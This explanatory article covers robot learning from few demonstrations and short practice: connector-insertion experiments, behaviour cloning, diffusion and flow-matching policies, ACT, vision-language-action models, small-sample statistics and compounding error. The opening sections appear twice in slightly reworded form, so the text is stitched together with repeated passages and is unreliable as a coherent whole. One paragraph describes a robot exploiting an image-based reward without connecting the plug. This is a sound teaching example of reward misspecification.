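# Robot learning from demonstration and reinforcement with little data, and its safety limits

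## What does it mean for a robot to learn with little data?

In robot learning, a robot acquires a behaviour from data instead of following a program that an engineer wrote step by step. The data may be recordings of people doing the task (learning from demonstration, or imitation learning) or the outcomes of the robot's own attempts (reinforcement learning, RL), and many systems use both. Demonstrations take a person's time, and attempts on a real robot take hours, energy and equipment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it cannot continue. This is why researchers want methods that need little data, and why they worry about how far anyone can trust the resulting behaviour.

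### Plugging in a connector

*Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly* (2023) describes pushing a part into a matching hole as a common and essential task in manufacturing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm plug three kinds of electrical connector into their sockets. The arm has to align the plug to within about a millimetre, then push hard enough to overcome friction.

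A hand-written program for this can be a single line:

u = −k (x − x\*)

Here x is the position of the gripper, x\* is the measured position of the socket, k is a fixed gain and u is the movement command. The gripper moves toward the socket and slows as it gets closer. In the team's own tests, this program inserted a USB plug in 25 of 25 trials when the socket's position was known exactly, but in only 15 of 25 when the team added an error of ±1 mm to x\*. With the most awkward connector, the error reduced successes from 13 of 25 to 6 of 25. The program relies entirely on x\* to locate the socket, so an error in x\* sends the gripper to the wrong place.

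In a demonstration, a person steers the arm through the insertion with a joystick while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. The recording captures small corrections that nobody would know how to write as a formula, but it contains nothing about situations the person never got into.

A reward is a number. For the USB plug, it was 1 if the computer detected a live electrical connection and 0 otherwise, which defined success but left the robot to work out how to achieve it. After training on this reward alone, the robot succeeded in 4 or 11 of 25 attempts, depending on the learning algorithm. With the joystick demonstrations added, it succeeded in all 25 attempts with the exact position, but in only 8 with the millimetre error. The most robust result under this reward came from keeping the hand-written program and having the robot learn a correction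 to it, which succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with the exact position and 21 of 25 with the error.

Rewards can also teach a robot the wrong behavior. In another version of the experiment, the reward measured how closely the camera image resembled a picture of the finished insertion. The robot sometimes learned to lower the plug in front of the socket or behind it, which produced a roughly matching image without connecting the plug.

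### The vocabulary

An *observation* is the data from the robot's sensors at one moment. In the connector task, it was either a small grey image or the gripper's position and the vertical force on it. Observations are always partial. For example, a camera image can show a part's shape but not its mass or friction. An *action* is the robot's next command, which in this task was a small movement of the gripper, up to ten times a second. The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt (also called an episode or a rollout). The *reward* r is the score for each step of a trajectory.

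The two routes to a policy optimise different things. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, takes the recorded pairs of observation o and action a and adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π(a | o), summed over the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible on average:

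maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the steps t of an attempt

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this objective amounts to the probability of finishing the task.

The sums run over different data. Behaviour cloning scores the policy on observations that the demonstrator produced, while RL scores it on trajectories that the policy itself produces. A cloned policy can therefore match its recordings almost perfectly and still fail on the robot. RL directly measures how well the policy performs when it acts, but this requires the policy to make attempts at the task.

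### From playback to pretrained models

To program the earliest robots that learned by demonstration, an operator moved the arm through a series of positions and the arm replayed them, which worked on an assembly line where every part was identical. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted van from camera and laser images. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, and it followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network was learning from a human driver in under five minutes and driving at up to 20 miles per hour. For a long time afterwards, researchers mostly trained a separate policy for each robot and each task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the change since then: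 RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots, ACT learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, and RT-2 became the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model pretrained on images and text that outputs robot actions. Developers now commonly fine-tune a finished VLA, which means training it further on their own task. One such model, π0.5, is still a popular starting point more than a year after its release, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

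### Little of what?

Because of this history, "little data" has three meanings, and papers do not always specify which one applies. It can mean few demonstrations of the task, only minutes or hours of practice on the physical robot, or learning with no simulator and no pretraining on other data.

A method that needs little in one of these senses often needs a lot in another. The first ALVINN needed no human driving, but it depended on a simulator, and generating the pictures took about six hours of computing. The 1990 version needed a few minutes of human driving and no simulator. A VLA may learn a new task from a modest number of demonstrations, but π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was first trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

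HIL-SERL, a system by Luo and colleagues, is harder to classify. It starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains for 1 to 2.5 hours on the robot, which is little by most standards. But it also uses a vision network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and a person watches the training and takes over the controls when the robot needs correcting. Those corrections are also data, though they aren't included in the number of demonstrations.

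In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the person who corrects the robot with a program, AutoSERL. It compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration and pulls the arm back when it strays or gets stuck. By the team's own count, after eight minutes of practice the robot succeeded in all 50 trials of inserting a USB connector and all 50 of inserting a plug. An older method, given 20 demonstrations and the same eight minutes, succeeded in 20 of 50 USB trials and none of the 50 plug trials. I would hesitate to treat the paper's title as a general rule, though.

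## What does it mean for a robot to learn with little data?

In robot learning, a machine acquires a behaviour from data instead of following a program that an engineer has written step by step. The data may be recordings of people doing the task (learning from demonstration, or imitation learning) or the outcomes of the robot's own attempts (reinforcement learning, RL), and many systems use both. Demonstrations take a person's time, and attempts on a real robot take hours, energy and equipment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it cannot continue. Researchers therefore want methods that need little data, but they worry about how far anyone can trust the resulting behaviour.

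### Plugging in a connector

One task a robot can learn is pushing a part into a matching hole, which *Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly* (2023) describes as common and essential in manufacturing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm plug three kinds of electrical connector into their sockets. The arm had to align the plug to within about a millimetre and then push hard enough to overcome friction.

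A hand-written program for this can be a single line:

u = −k (x − x\*)

Here x is the position of the gripper, x\* is the measured position of the socket, k is a fixed gain and u is the movement command. The gripper moves towards x\*, slowing as it gets closer, and the program cannot detect an error in x\*. In the team's own tests, the program inserted a USB plug in 25 of 25 trials when x\* was exact, and in 15 of 25 when the team added an error of ±1 mm. On the most awkward connector, the same error reduced the number of successful insertions from 13 of 25 to 6 of 25.

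In a demonstration, a person steers the arm through the insertion with a joystick while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. The recording captures small corrections that nobody would know how to write as a formula, but it contains no data about situations the person never encountered.

A reward is a number. For the USB plug, it was 1 if the computer detected a live electrical connection and 0 otherwise, which defined success but left the robot to work out how to achieve it. After training with that reward alone, the robot succeeded in 4 or 11 of 25 trials, depending on the learning algorithm. Adding the joystick demonstrations raised this to 25 of 25, but only 8 of 25 with the millimetre position error. The most robust result under this reward came from keeping the hand-written program and having the robot learn a correction to it, which succeeded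 in 22 of 25 trials with the exact position and 21 of 25 with the error.

Rewards can also go wrong. In another version of the experiment, the reward measured how closely the camera image resembled a picture of the finished insertion. The robot sometimes learned to lower the plug in front of the socket or behind it, which matched the picture fairly well but did not connect the plug.

### The vocabulary

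An *observation* is the robot's sensor data at one moment. In the connector task, it was either a small grey image or the gripper's position together with the vertical force on it. Observations are always partial, since a camera image can show a part's shape but not its mass or friction. An *action* is the robot's next command, here a small movement of the gripper, up to ten times a second. The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, which researchers also call an episode or a rollout. The *reward* r is the score for each step of a trajectory.

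The two routes to a policy optimise different things. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, takes the recorded pairs of observation o and action a and adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π(a | o), summed over the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible on average:

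maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the steps t of an attempt

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues note in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this objective amounts to the probability of finishing the task.

The sum in behaviour cloning scores the policy on observations that the demonstrator produced, while the sum in RL scores it on trajectories that the policy itself produces. A cloned policy can therefore match its recordings almost perfectly and still fail on the robot. RL directly measures how well the policy performs when it acts, but this requires attempts at the task.

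### From playback to pretrained models

The earliest robots programmed by demonstration only replayed the positions an operator had moved their arms through, which worked on an assembly line where every part was identical. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted van from camera and laser images. Trained on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, it followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn from a human driver in under five minutes and drive at up to 20 miles per hour. For a long time afterwards, researchers mostly trained a separate policy for each robot and each task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the change since then. RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes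 on 13 robots, ACT learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, and RT-2 became the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model pretrained on images and text that outputs robot actions. Developers now commonly fine-tune a finished VLA, training it further on their own task. The VLA π0.5 is still a popular starting point more than a year after its release, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

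### Little of what?

"Little data" can mean few demonstrations of the task, only minutes or hours of practice on the physical robot, or learning with no simulator and no pretraining on other data.

A method that uses little data in one of these senses often uses a lot in another. The first ALVINN needed no human driving, but it depended on a simulator, and Pomerleau recalled in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that generating the images took about six hours of computing. The later version needed a few minutes of human driving and no simulator. A VLA may learn a new task from a modest number of demonstrations, but π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data before any fine-tuning.

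HIL-SERL, a system from Luo and colleagues, is harder to classify. It starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains for 1 to 2.5 hours on the robot, which is little by most standards. But it also uses a vision network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and a person watches the training and takes over the controls when the robot needs correcting. Those corrections are also data, although they aren't included in the number of demonstrations.

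Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automated the corrections. Their program compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration and steers the arm back towards the recording when it strays or gets stuck. After eight minutes of practice, by the team's own count, the robot inserted a USB connector and a plug in 50 of 50 trials each. An older method with 20 demonstrations and the same practice time succeeded in 20 of 50 trials with the USB connector and none of 50 with the plug. Besides the demonstration, the robot had the help of a scene that did not vary between attempts, a person who labelled the successes by hand, and two recovery points that someone had marked on the recording in advance.

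Practice can also replace some demonstrations. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, followed by practice with human correction, outperformed an ACT policy trained on 100 demonstrations on all five test tasks. Whether this saves money depends on whether an hour of the robot's time costs more than an hour of the demonstrator's.

### When the situation changes

A policy learns from one set of situations and then has to act in another. Researchers call the difference *distribution shift*. It has two sources, which require different remedies.

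A policy can itself cause a shift between the situations in its training data and those the robot meets, even if the road and the weather stay the same. Pomerleau saw this problem when he trained the ALVINN network on a human driver's steering. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of the view from a bad position or of how to steer back. When the network drives, it drifts a little and reaches positions for which it has no examples. Small errors can lead to larger ones in this way, which is known as compounding error. Pomerleau used software to create the missing views, shifting each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjusting the steering direction to match.

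Distribution shift can also come from changes in the robot's surroundings. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy for folding T-shirts with two arms, which succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran the same policy with the shirts in the same starting positions, and it failed all 8 trials. They suspected distribution shift but did not identify which change was responsible.

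Examples of recovery from drifting would not obviously have helped there, because the whole scene may already have looked different in the first frame. Training data that includes such changes helps, as does testing the robot again after each change. In practice, drift and scene changes mix. A moved lamp may cause a slightly wrong reach, which then puts the arm where no demonstrator took it.

### What a success rate leaves out

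The usual measure of a policy is its *success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. This depends on what counts as success, which people disagree about more than one might expect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the empty cup over while putting it down. Two of the paper's authors watched this and called it a failure, while a third called it a success. A success rate also doesn't distinguish between failures. One of the paper's pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and mostly failed at lifting the pancake afterwards.

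*Throughput* is the number of successful completions per hour, so it also depends on speed. An *intervention* is any time a person has to correct, reset or rescue the robot. The three measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy takes a minute per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while another takes half a minute and succeeds 80% of the time. In an hour of running without stopping, the slow policy completes 57 tasks and fails 3 times, while the fast one completes 96 and fails 24 times. If a person needs three minutes to sort out each failure, throughput falls to about 50 an hour for the slow policy and 44 for the fast one.

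### How little a short test proves

Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run only 10 or 20 of them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate, the one that thousands of trials would reveal, could be quite different. The standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the true rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. For 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from almost one in three to about one in eighty.

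Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of about 83% on the true success rate. With 180 successes in 200 trials, a 90% success rate, the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) points out that Clopper–Pearson bounds are somewhat looser than necessary, but even a tighter formula would leave a lot of uncertainty after only 20 trials.

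Comparing two policies is even harder. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 trials of each policy for the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. It also describes how to get by with fewer trials by scoring how far the robot got instead of only whether it finished. In one case it cites, establishing a difference took 18 trials with graded scores, compared with 80 pass-or-fail trials.

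Small tests can detect large effects. The T-shirt policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the reorganisation and 0 of 8 after it. The exact 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are about 41% to 85% and 0% to 37%. They do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent and all come from the same conditions, a requirement that *CORE-RL* (2026) states explicitly. Real tests often don't fully meet it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting layouts, and measured success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. The 25 trials are good evidence of how each policy performs from those five layouts, but rather weak evidence of how it would perform from a new one.

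Chance in training also affects how well a policy performs. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, far more than is usual, but states that it may still have missed small effects. Its uncertainty intervals apply only to the particular networks the team trained. Training again on the same demonstrations could produce a policy with a different true success rate, and more trials of the old policy would not reveal that difference.

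## How does a robot turn demonstrations into behaviour?

When a person demonstrates a task, cameras and joint sensors record the observations fairly easily, but the actions are harder to record because the robot's sensors don't register everything the person's hands do.

### Recording a person

The most direct way to demonstrate a task is to move the robot's arm through it by hand. The joint sensors record the path, and the arm can reach every pose in the recording. However, a force sensor in the arm measures the person's push together with the object's resistance, and the person often blocks the cameras.

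Steering the robot remotely keeps the person out of the scene. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed system that costs less than $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. If the operator used a virtual-reality controller instead, a program would have to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper where the operator's hand is, and for a six-jointed arm this calculation often fails near awkward poses. Six volunteers threaded a zip tie faster at a higher recording rate, taking 20 seconds on average at 50 commands a second and 33 seconds at 5 commands a second.

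ALOHA records force only indirectly. When the follower's fingers close on a battery, they stop at its surface, but the operator can keep closing the leader's fingers. The motor controller responds to the gap between the two positions by making the follower squeeze harder. Zhao's team therefore used the leader's positions as the actions, since a policy trained on the follower's positions might touch the battery without gripping it.

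People can also demonstrate with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, with no robot present. This is quick and works almost anywhere, but it records the gripper's path, not an arm's joint angles. Gao and colleagues point out that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. A demonstrator can easily record a movement that would take the robot past a joint limit. The recording also lacks contact forces unless the gripper has a force sensor.

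Video of people is plentiful, but it contains no robot commands, and a hand squeezing an object looks much like a hand resting on it. Kadam and Parsa describe two remedies. One is to train a network to compress the change between video frames into a code, called a latent action, which a small decoder later converts into robot commands. The other is to describe human and robot movements in the same terms, as changes in the position of the hand or gripper. Nvidia took the second approach for its humanoid model GR00T N1.7, whose pretraining included 20,000 hours of first-person video.

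### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Once the recordings contain actions, behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning:

1. Draw a batch of observations o and recorded actions a.
2. Compute the network's predicted action π(o) for each observation.
3. Measure the squared distance between prediction and recording.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average distance.
5. Repeat until the error on recordings held back from training stops falling.

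The loss function is therefore

L = average of ‖π(o) − a‖²

This is a special case of making the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. If the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on π(o), then

−log π(a | o) = ‖π(o) − a‖² / 2σ² + a constant

and minimising one side minimises the other. The squared error thus assumes that each observation has a single best action, with some scatter around it.

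### Why averaging steers into the obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left (a = −1) and half on the right (a = +1). If the policy predicts the action â, its expected loss is

½(â + 1)² + ½(â − 1)² = â² + 1

which is lowest at â = 0, straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the loss has its minimum at the average of the recorded actions however many there are. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error helps only partly. With a 60–40 split, the minimum moves to the majority's side, but with an even split every action from −1 to +1 has the same loss.

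Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. A network that predicted one fixed path for each image never succeeded. It also failed all 20 trials on a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. In the same experiment, a policy that had learned only one of the two grasps succeeded in 85% of its 20 trials. A policy evidently doesn't have to reproduce every way of doing a task, as long as it doesn't blend them.

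Deleting the demonstrations that pass on the left works until something blocks the right-hand side. It is also hard to do in a large collection of recordings, because nobody has labelled the routes.

### Sampling an action

The alternative is to have the policy learn the whole distribution of recorded actions and draw one sample from it. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a method from image generation. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a recorded sequence of actions A, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy sequence, the observation and the noise level k:

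L = ‖ε − ε̂(o, A + ε, k)‖²

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, adding a little fresh noise each time, until a clean sequence of actions remains. Chi's team trained with 100 noise levels but used 10 steps on the robot, which together took about a tenth of a second.

The researchers tested the method on a real arm that had to push a T-shaped block into a target outline. By their own measurements, the best version succeeded in 95% of 20 trials, compared with 20% for the better of two older methods. The team left the demonstrators' pauses in the training data, which put the older methods at a disadvantage because they tended to copy the pauses and get stuck.

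*Flow matching* does the same job with a simpler rule, and many current robot models use it. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the standard form. The training procedure is:

1. Draw an observation o and the sequence of actions A that followed it in the recording.
2. Draw a sequence of random noise z of the same length, and a time t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix them: Aₜ = tA + (1 − t)z.
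4. Compute the network's output b(Aₜ, t, o), a direction in which to change the mixture.
5. Adjust the network to reduce ‖b(Aₜ, t, o) − (A − z)‖², and repeat with new draws.

To produce a movement:

1. Read the observation o, draw noise z, and set A = z and t = 0.
2. Replace A with A + b(A, t, o)/n and t with t + 1/n.
3. Repeat step 2 until t reaches 1. Pan's team used n = 9.
4. Send the finished actions, or the first part of them, to the robot, then read the sensors again and start over.

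It may seem odd that this avoids averaging, since step 5 of the training uses a squared error as well. The obstacle example shows why. With only the actions −1 and +1 in the data, and noise from a standard bell curve, the best possible network has the formula

b(x, t) = [tanh(tx / (1 − t)²) − x] / (1 − t)

where x is the partly formed action. Take a starting noise of 0.5 and four steps. The action goes from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.305, 0.425 and finally 1.00. At first the noise contains no information about the side, so the network points towards the average, zero. As t grows, a positive x becomes evidence that the recorded action was +1, and the prediction moves to that side. A starting noise of −0.5 leads to −1 in the same way. The network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that fit the action formed so far.

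Starting points near zero work less well. In four steps, a start of 0.1 reaches only 0.80, and starts closer to zero end up closer to the obstacle. Taking more steps narrows the range of starting points with this problem, but there is a limit to how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Datres and colleagues proved that this limits how many well-separated routes a policy can represent. Their flow-matching policy succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts with two routes and 91% with four, but in only 44% and 49% on the two tasks with 16 routes. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 1,000 attempts each.

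### Action chunks and ACT

A policy that samples one movement at a time might choose "left" now and "right" a moment later, and the robot would move back and forth in front of the obstacle. An action chunk prevents this within the chunk, because the policy samples the whole sequence together. Chunks also slow the growth of small errors, and they help with pauses in a demonstration, which a policy that predicts one step at a time can copy indefinitely.

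Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks to this kind of robot learning with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), the policy they trained on ALOHA's recordings. In simulation, the success rate averaged over four settings rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, then fell slightly with longer chunks. A robot carrying out a long chunk cannot react until the chunk ends. Chi and colleagues found the same trade-off and got the best results on most tasks when the robot carried out eight actions before predicting again.

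ACT handles variation between demonstrations differently from diffusion. During training, a second network reads the recorded chunk and compresses it into a few numbers z, the "style" of that demonstration. The policy receives z along with the camera images and joint positions, and predicts the chunk. The loss is

L = |Â − A| + β · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I))

where Â is the predicted chunk, q(z) is the second network's distribution over styles, and the KL term penalises styles that stray from a standard bell curve. On the robot, z is simply zero, so the same observation always produces the same chunk. ACT predicts a new chunk at every time step and takes a weighted average of all the predictions for the current moment. That smooths the motion, although it would bring the averaging problem back if overlapping chunks disagreed about the route.

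In the team's own trials, ACT inserted a battery 24 times out of 25, opened a small cup 21 times and threaded a velcro tie 5 times. In simulation, removing z reduced the success rate from 35.3% to 2% when ACT learned from human demonstrations, but made almost no difference when it learned from a program's demonstrations. Datres and colleagues argue, however, that ACT's default β of 10 is so large that z probably can't distinguish between routes. In their two-route task, z stopped carrying information at a β of about 0.6. That threshold depends on the scale of the loss, so it won't be exactly the same for ACT. But if they are right, the benefit of z must come from something other than distinguishing between routes.

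### How often do demonstrations disagree?

Researchers long credited Diffusion Policy's success to its handling of left-or-right choices. Pan and colleagues challenged this explanation by training networks of the same design on 28 common benchmarks, either to sample actions by flow matching or to predict a single action with squared error. Sampling was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. If sampled actions split between left and right, averaging them should make the robot fail badly, but averaging 64 of them reduced success on the T-block task only from 97% to 95%.

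Chi and colleagues reported that their policy went around the T-block on either side equally often, whereas Pan's team found that every sample from a symmetrical starting point went to the same side. The teams used different generative methods, which may explain some of the difference.

Pan's team attribute the remaining advantage to training with noise and computing the answer in several steps. As a test, they used a trained policy to generate demonstrations in which the same observation always led to the same action. Flow matching still outperformed regression, 72% to 64%. But the gap was wider with the original human demonstrations, 78% to 58%, so human variation may explain part of the difference.

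Datres and colleagues directly estimated the number of distinct options in several datasets. They found between 1.0 and about 1.2 per observation in the simulated benchmarks, and about 2.3 in their tissue-grasping recordings. This fits both sets of results, since averaging fails when demonstrations split between options, but the usual benchmarks contain few such splits. Whether large collections of real robot data contain more is an open question.

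### Movement primitives

Before neural networks took over, a common way to learn from a single demonstration was the *dynamic movement primitive*. It treats the movement as a spring that pulls the gripper towards a goal, plus a learned push that gives the path its shape. For each coordinate x of the gripper,

τ v̇ = K(g − x) − D v + (g − x₀) f(s)

τ ẋ = v,  τ ṡ = −α s

Here v is a scaled velocity, a dot means the rate of change, x₀ is the start, g is the goal, K and D are the stiffness and damping of the spring, and τ sets the duration. The clock s starts at 1 and decays towards zero. The learned part is f(s), a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps multiplied by s:

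f(s) = s · Σ wᵢψᵢ(s) / Σ ψᵢ(s)

To learn the weights wᵢ, the robot puts the recorded positions, velocities and accelerations into the first equation, solves for f at every moment, and fits the bumps to the result. The fit is a linear regression that takes a fraction of a second. Because f fades as s decays, the spring eventually brings the gripper to the goal, even if something nudges it on the way.

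The same weights work for a new start, goal or duration, but the shape of the path scales with the distance g − x₀, separately in each direction. Suppose the demonstrator lifted a part over a 10 cm barrier and put it down 1 cm higher than it started. If the new goal is 3 cm above the start, the arc becomes 30 cm tall. If the goal is 1 cm below the start, the arc turns upside down and the arm moves toward a point 10 cm below its starting height, perhaps into the table. If the demonstrated start and goal were at the same height, the equation can't represent the arc. Later versions avoid these problems by removing the factor g − x₀ from the learned push. A basic primitive also has no camera input, so another program has to supply the goal, and the path stays the same even if the barrier is taller.

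### Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

A primitive copies a path, and behaviour cloning copies a response to each observation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead estimates the reward that the demonstrator seems to have been maximising, then trains a policy to maximise it. This is attractive when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, because the robot may need different movements to reach the same goal.

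Formally, the method looks for a reward r under which no other policy outperforms the demonstrator:

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] for the demonstrator ≥ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] for every other policy

Many rewards satisfy this. A reward of zero everywhere does, because all policies then tie. Doubling a valid reward changes nothing either. One can also choose any function Φ of the situation and define

r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

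If Φ is zero at the end of an attempt, the added terms sum to −Φ(starting situation). The robot's actions can't change that value, so both rewards favour the same behaviour.

Other ambiguities are more practical. If a person always carries a full cup around a laptop, for example, the reward could penalise being near the laptop or favour the edge of the table. Both rewards explain the recordings, but they would lead to different paths once someone moved the laptop.

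Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version, assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward). This rules out the zero reward if the demonstrations clearly favour some trajectories. It can't rule out Φ, which adds the same amount to every trajectory from a given start, and it can't predict where the person would go if the laptop moved. The method is also slow, because testing a candidate reward generally means working out how a policy would behave under it. Without a good simulator, that can take far more robot time than the demonstrations saved.

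### The structure of a present-day VLA

Current VLAs mostly clone actions. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, such a model represents

π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

where Iₜ is one or more camera images, ℓₜ is the instruction, qₜ is the robot's joint positions or similar readings, and Aₜ is a chunk of future actions. Most models see only the present moment, so a robot that has already salted the soup may have no record of it.

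The largest part of the network is the pretrained vision-language model, which converts the pictures and the instruction into internal features that relate, say, the word "cup" to a region of the image. Another component turns these features into movements. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into small intervals and chose the intervals one by one, as a language model chooses words. This allows the predicted distribution to have two peaks, one for left and one for right, but it is slow. In π0, a smaller network called an action expert uses the larger model's features to produce a whole chunk of movements by flow matching. The training signal from an untrained action expert can damage what the larger model has learned, so some developers block that signal from reaching the larger model.

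The speeds below come from the models' own developers, as collected by Kadam and Parsa. They are not a ranking, since the hardware differs.

| Model | Parameters | Action output | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 55 billion | one interval at a time | 1–3 predictions a second |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | one interval at a time | about 6 predictions a second |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | chunk, by regression | 25 commands a second on a real two-armed robot |
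| π0 | 3.3 billion | chunk, by flow matching | 73 ms per chunk, up to 50 commands a second |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | chunk, by flow matching | 64 ms per 16 actions, 120 commands a second |

Current models still use ideas from the 2023 work. ACT's action chunks are now standard in models for arms and hands. Diffusion Policy's approach of generating actions from noise is now used mainly in the form of flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in the most advanced systems. Their list of action outputs does not include ACT's style variable. Regression is also still used in OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts a chunk directly with an absolute-error loss. Kadam and Parsa recommend this approach for narrow tasks, where the demonstrations are presumably more alike.

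Chunks also let a slow model control a fast robot. π0 needs 73 milliseconds to generate a chunk, and a robot running at 50 commands a second uses three or four actions in that time. If the robot stops to wait, its motion stutters, and if it keeps moving, the new chunk may not match the arm's new position. The Real-Time Chunking method leaves unchanged the old actions that will run in the meantime and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue smoothly from them. Those actions still come from an older camera image, so the robot cannot respond to anything that happens while they run.

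## Why do small copying errors grow, and what limits them?

Action chunks improved ACT's results even though they delay the robot's response to new camera images. The explanation depends on how a small error affects the steps after it.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited, and an attempt lasts T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If a mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. But a wrong action can carry the robot into a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, which gives

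expected extra cost ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

The classical result, by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, is slightly looser. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it,

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π\* the expert. Their ε is an average over the attempt, so the mistakes could all fall in the first step, where they do the most damage.

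With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10. If the risk is the same at every step, the worst case averages about 5 wrong steps per attempt, because about 90% of attempts contain no mistake and the rest go wrong for half their length on average.

Some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence when the model has to predict from its own previous output. Many robot tasks are more forgiving, because a gripper that is slightly off course is often still in a familiar situation.

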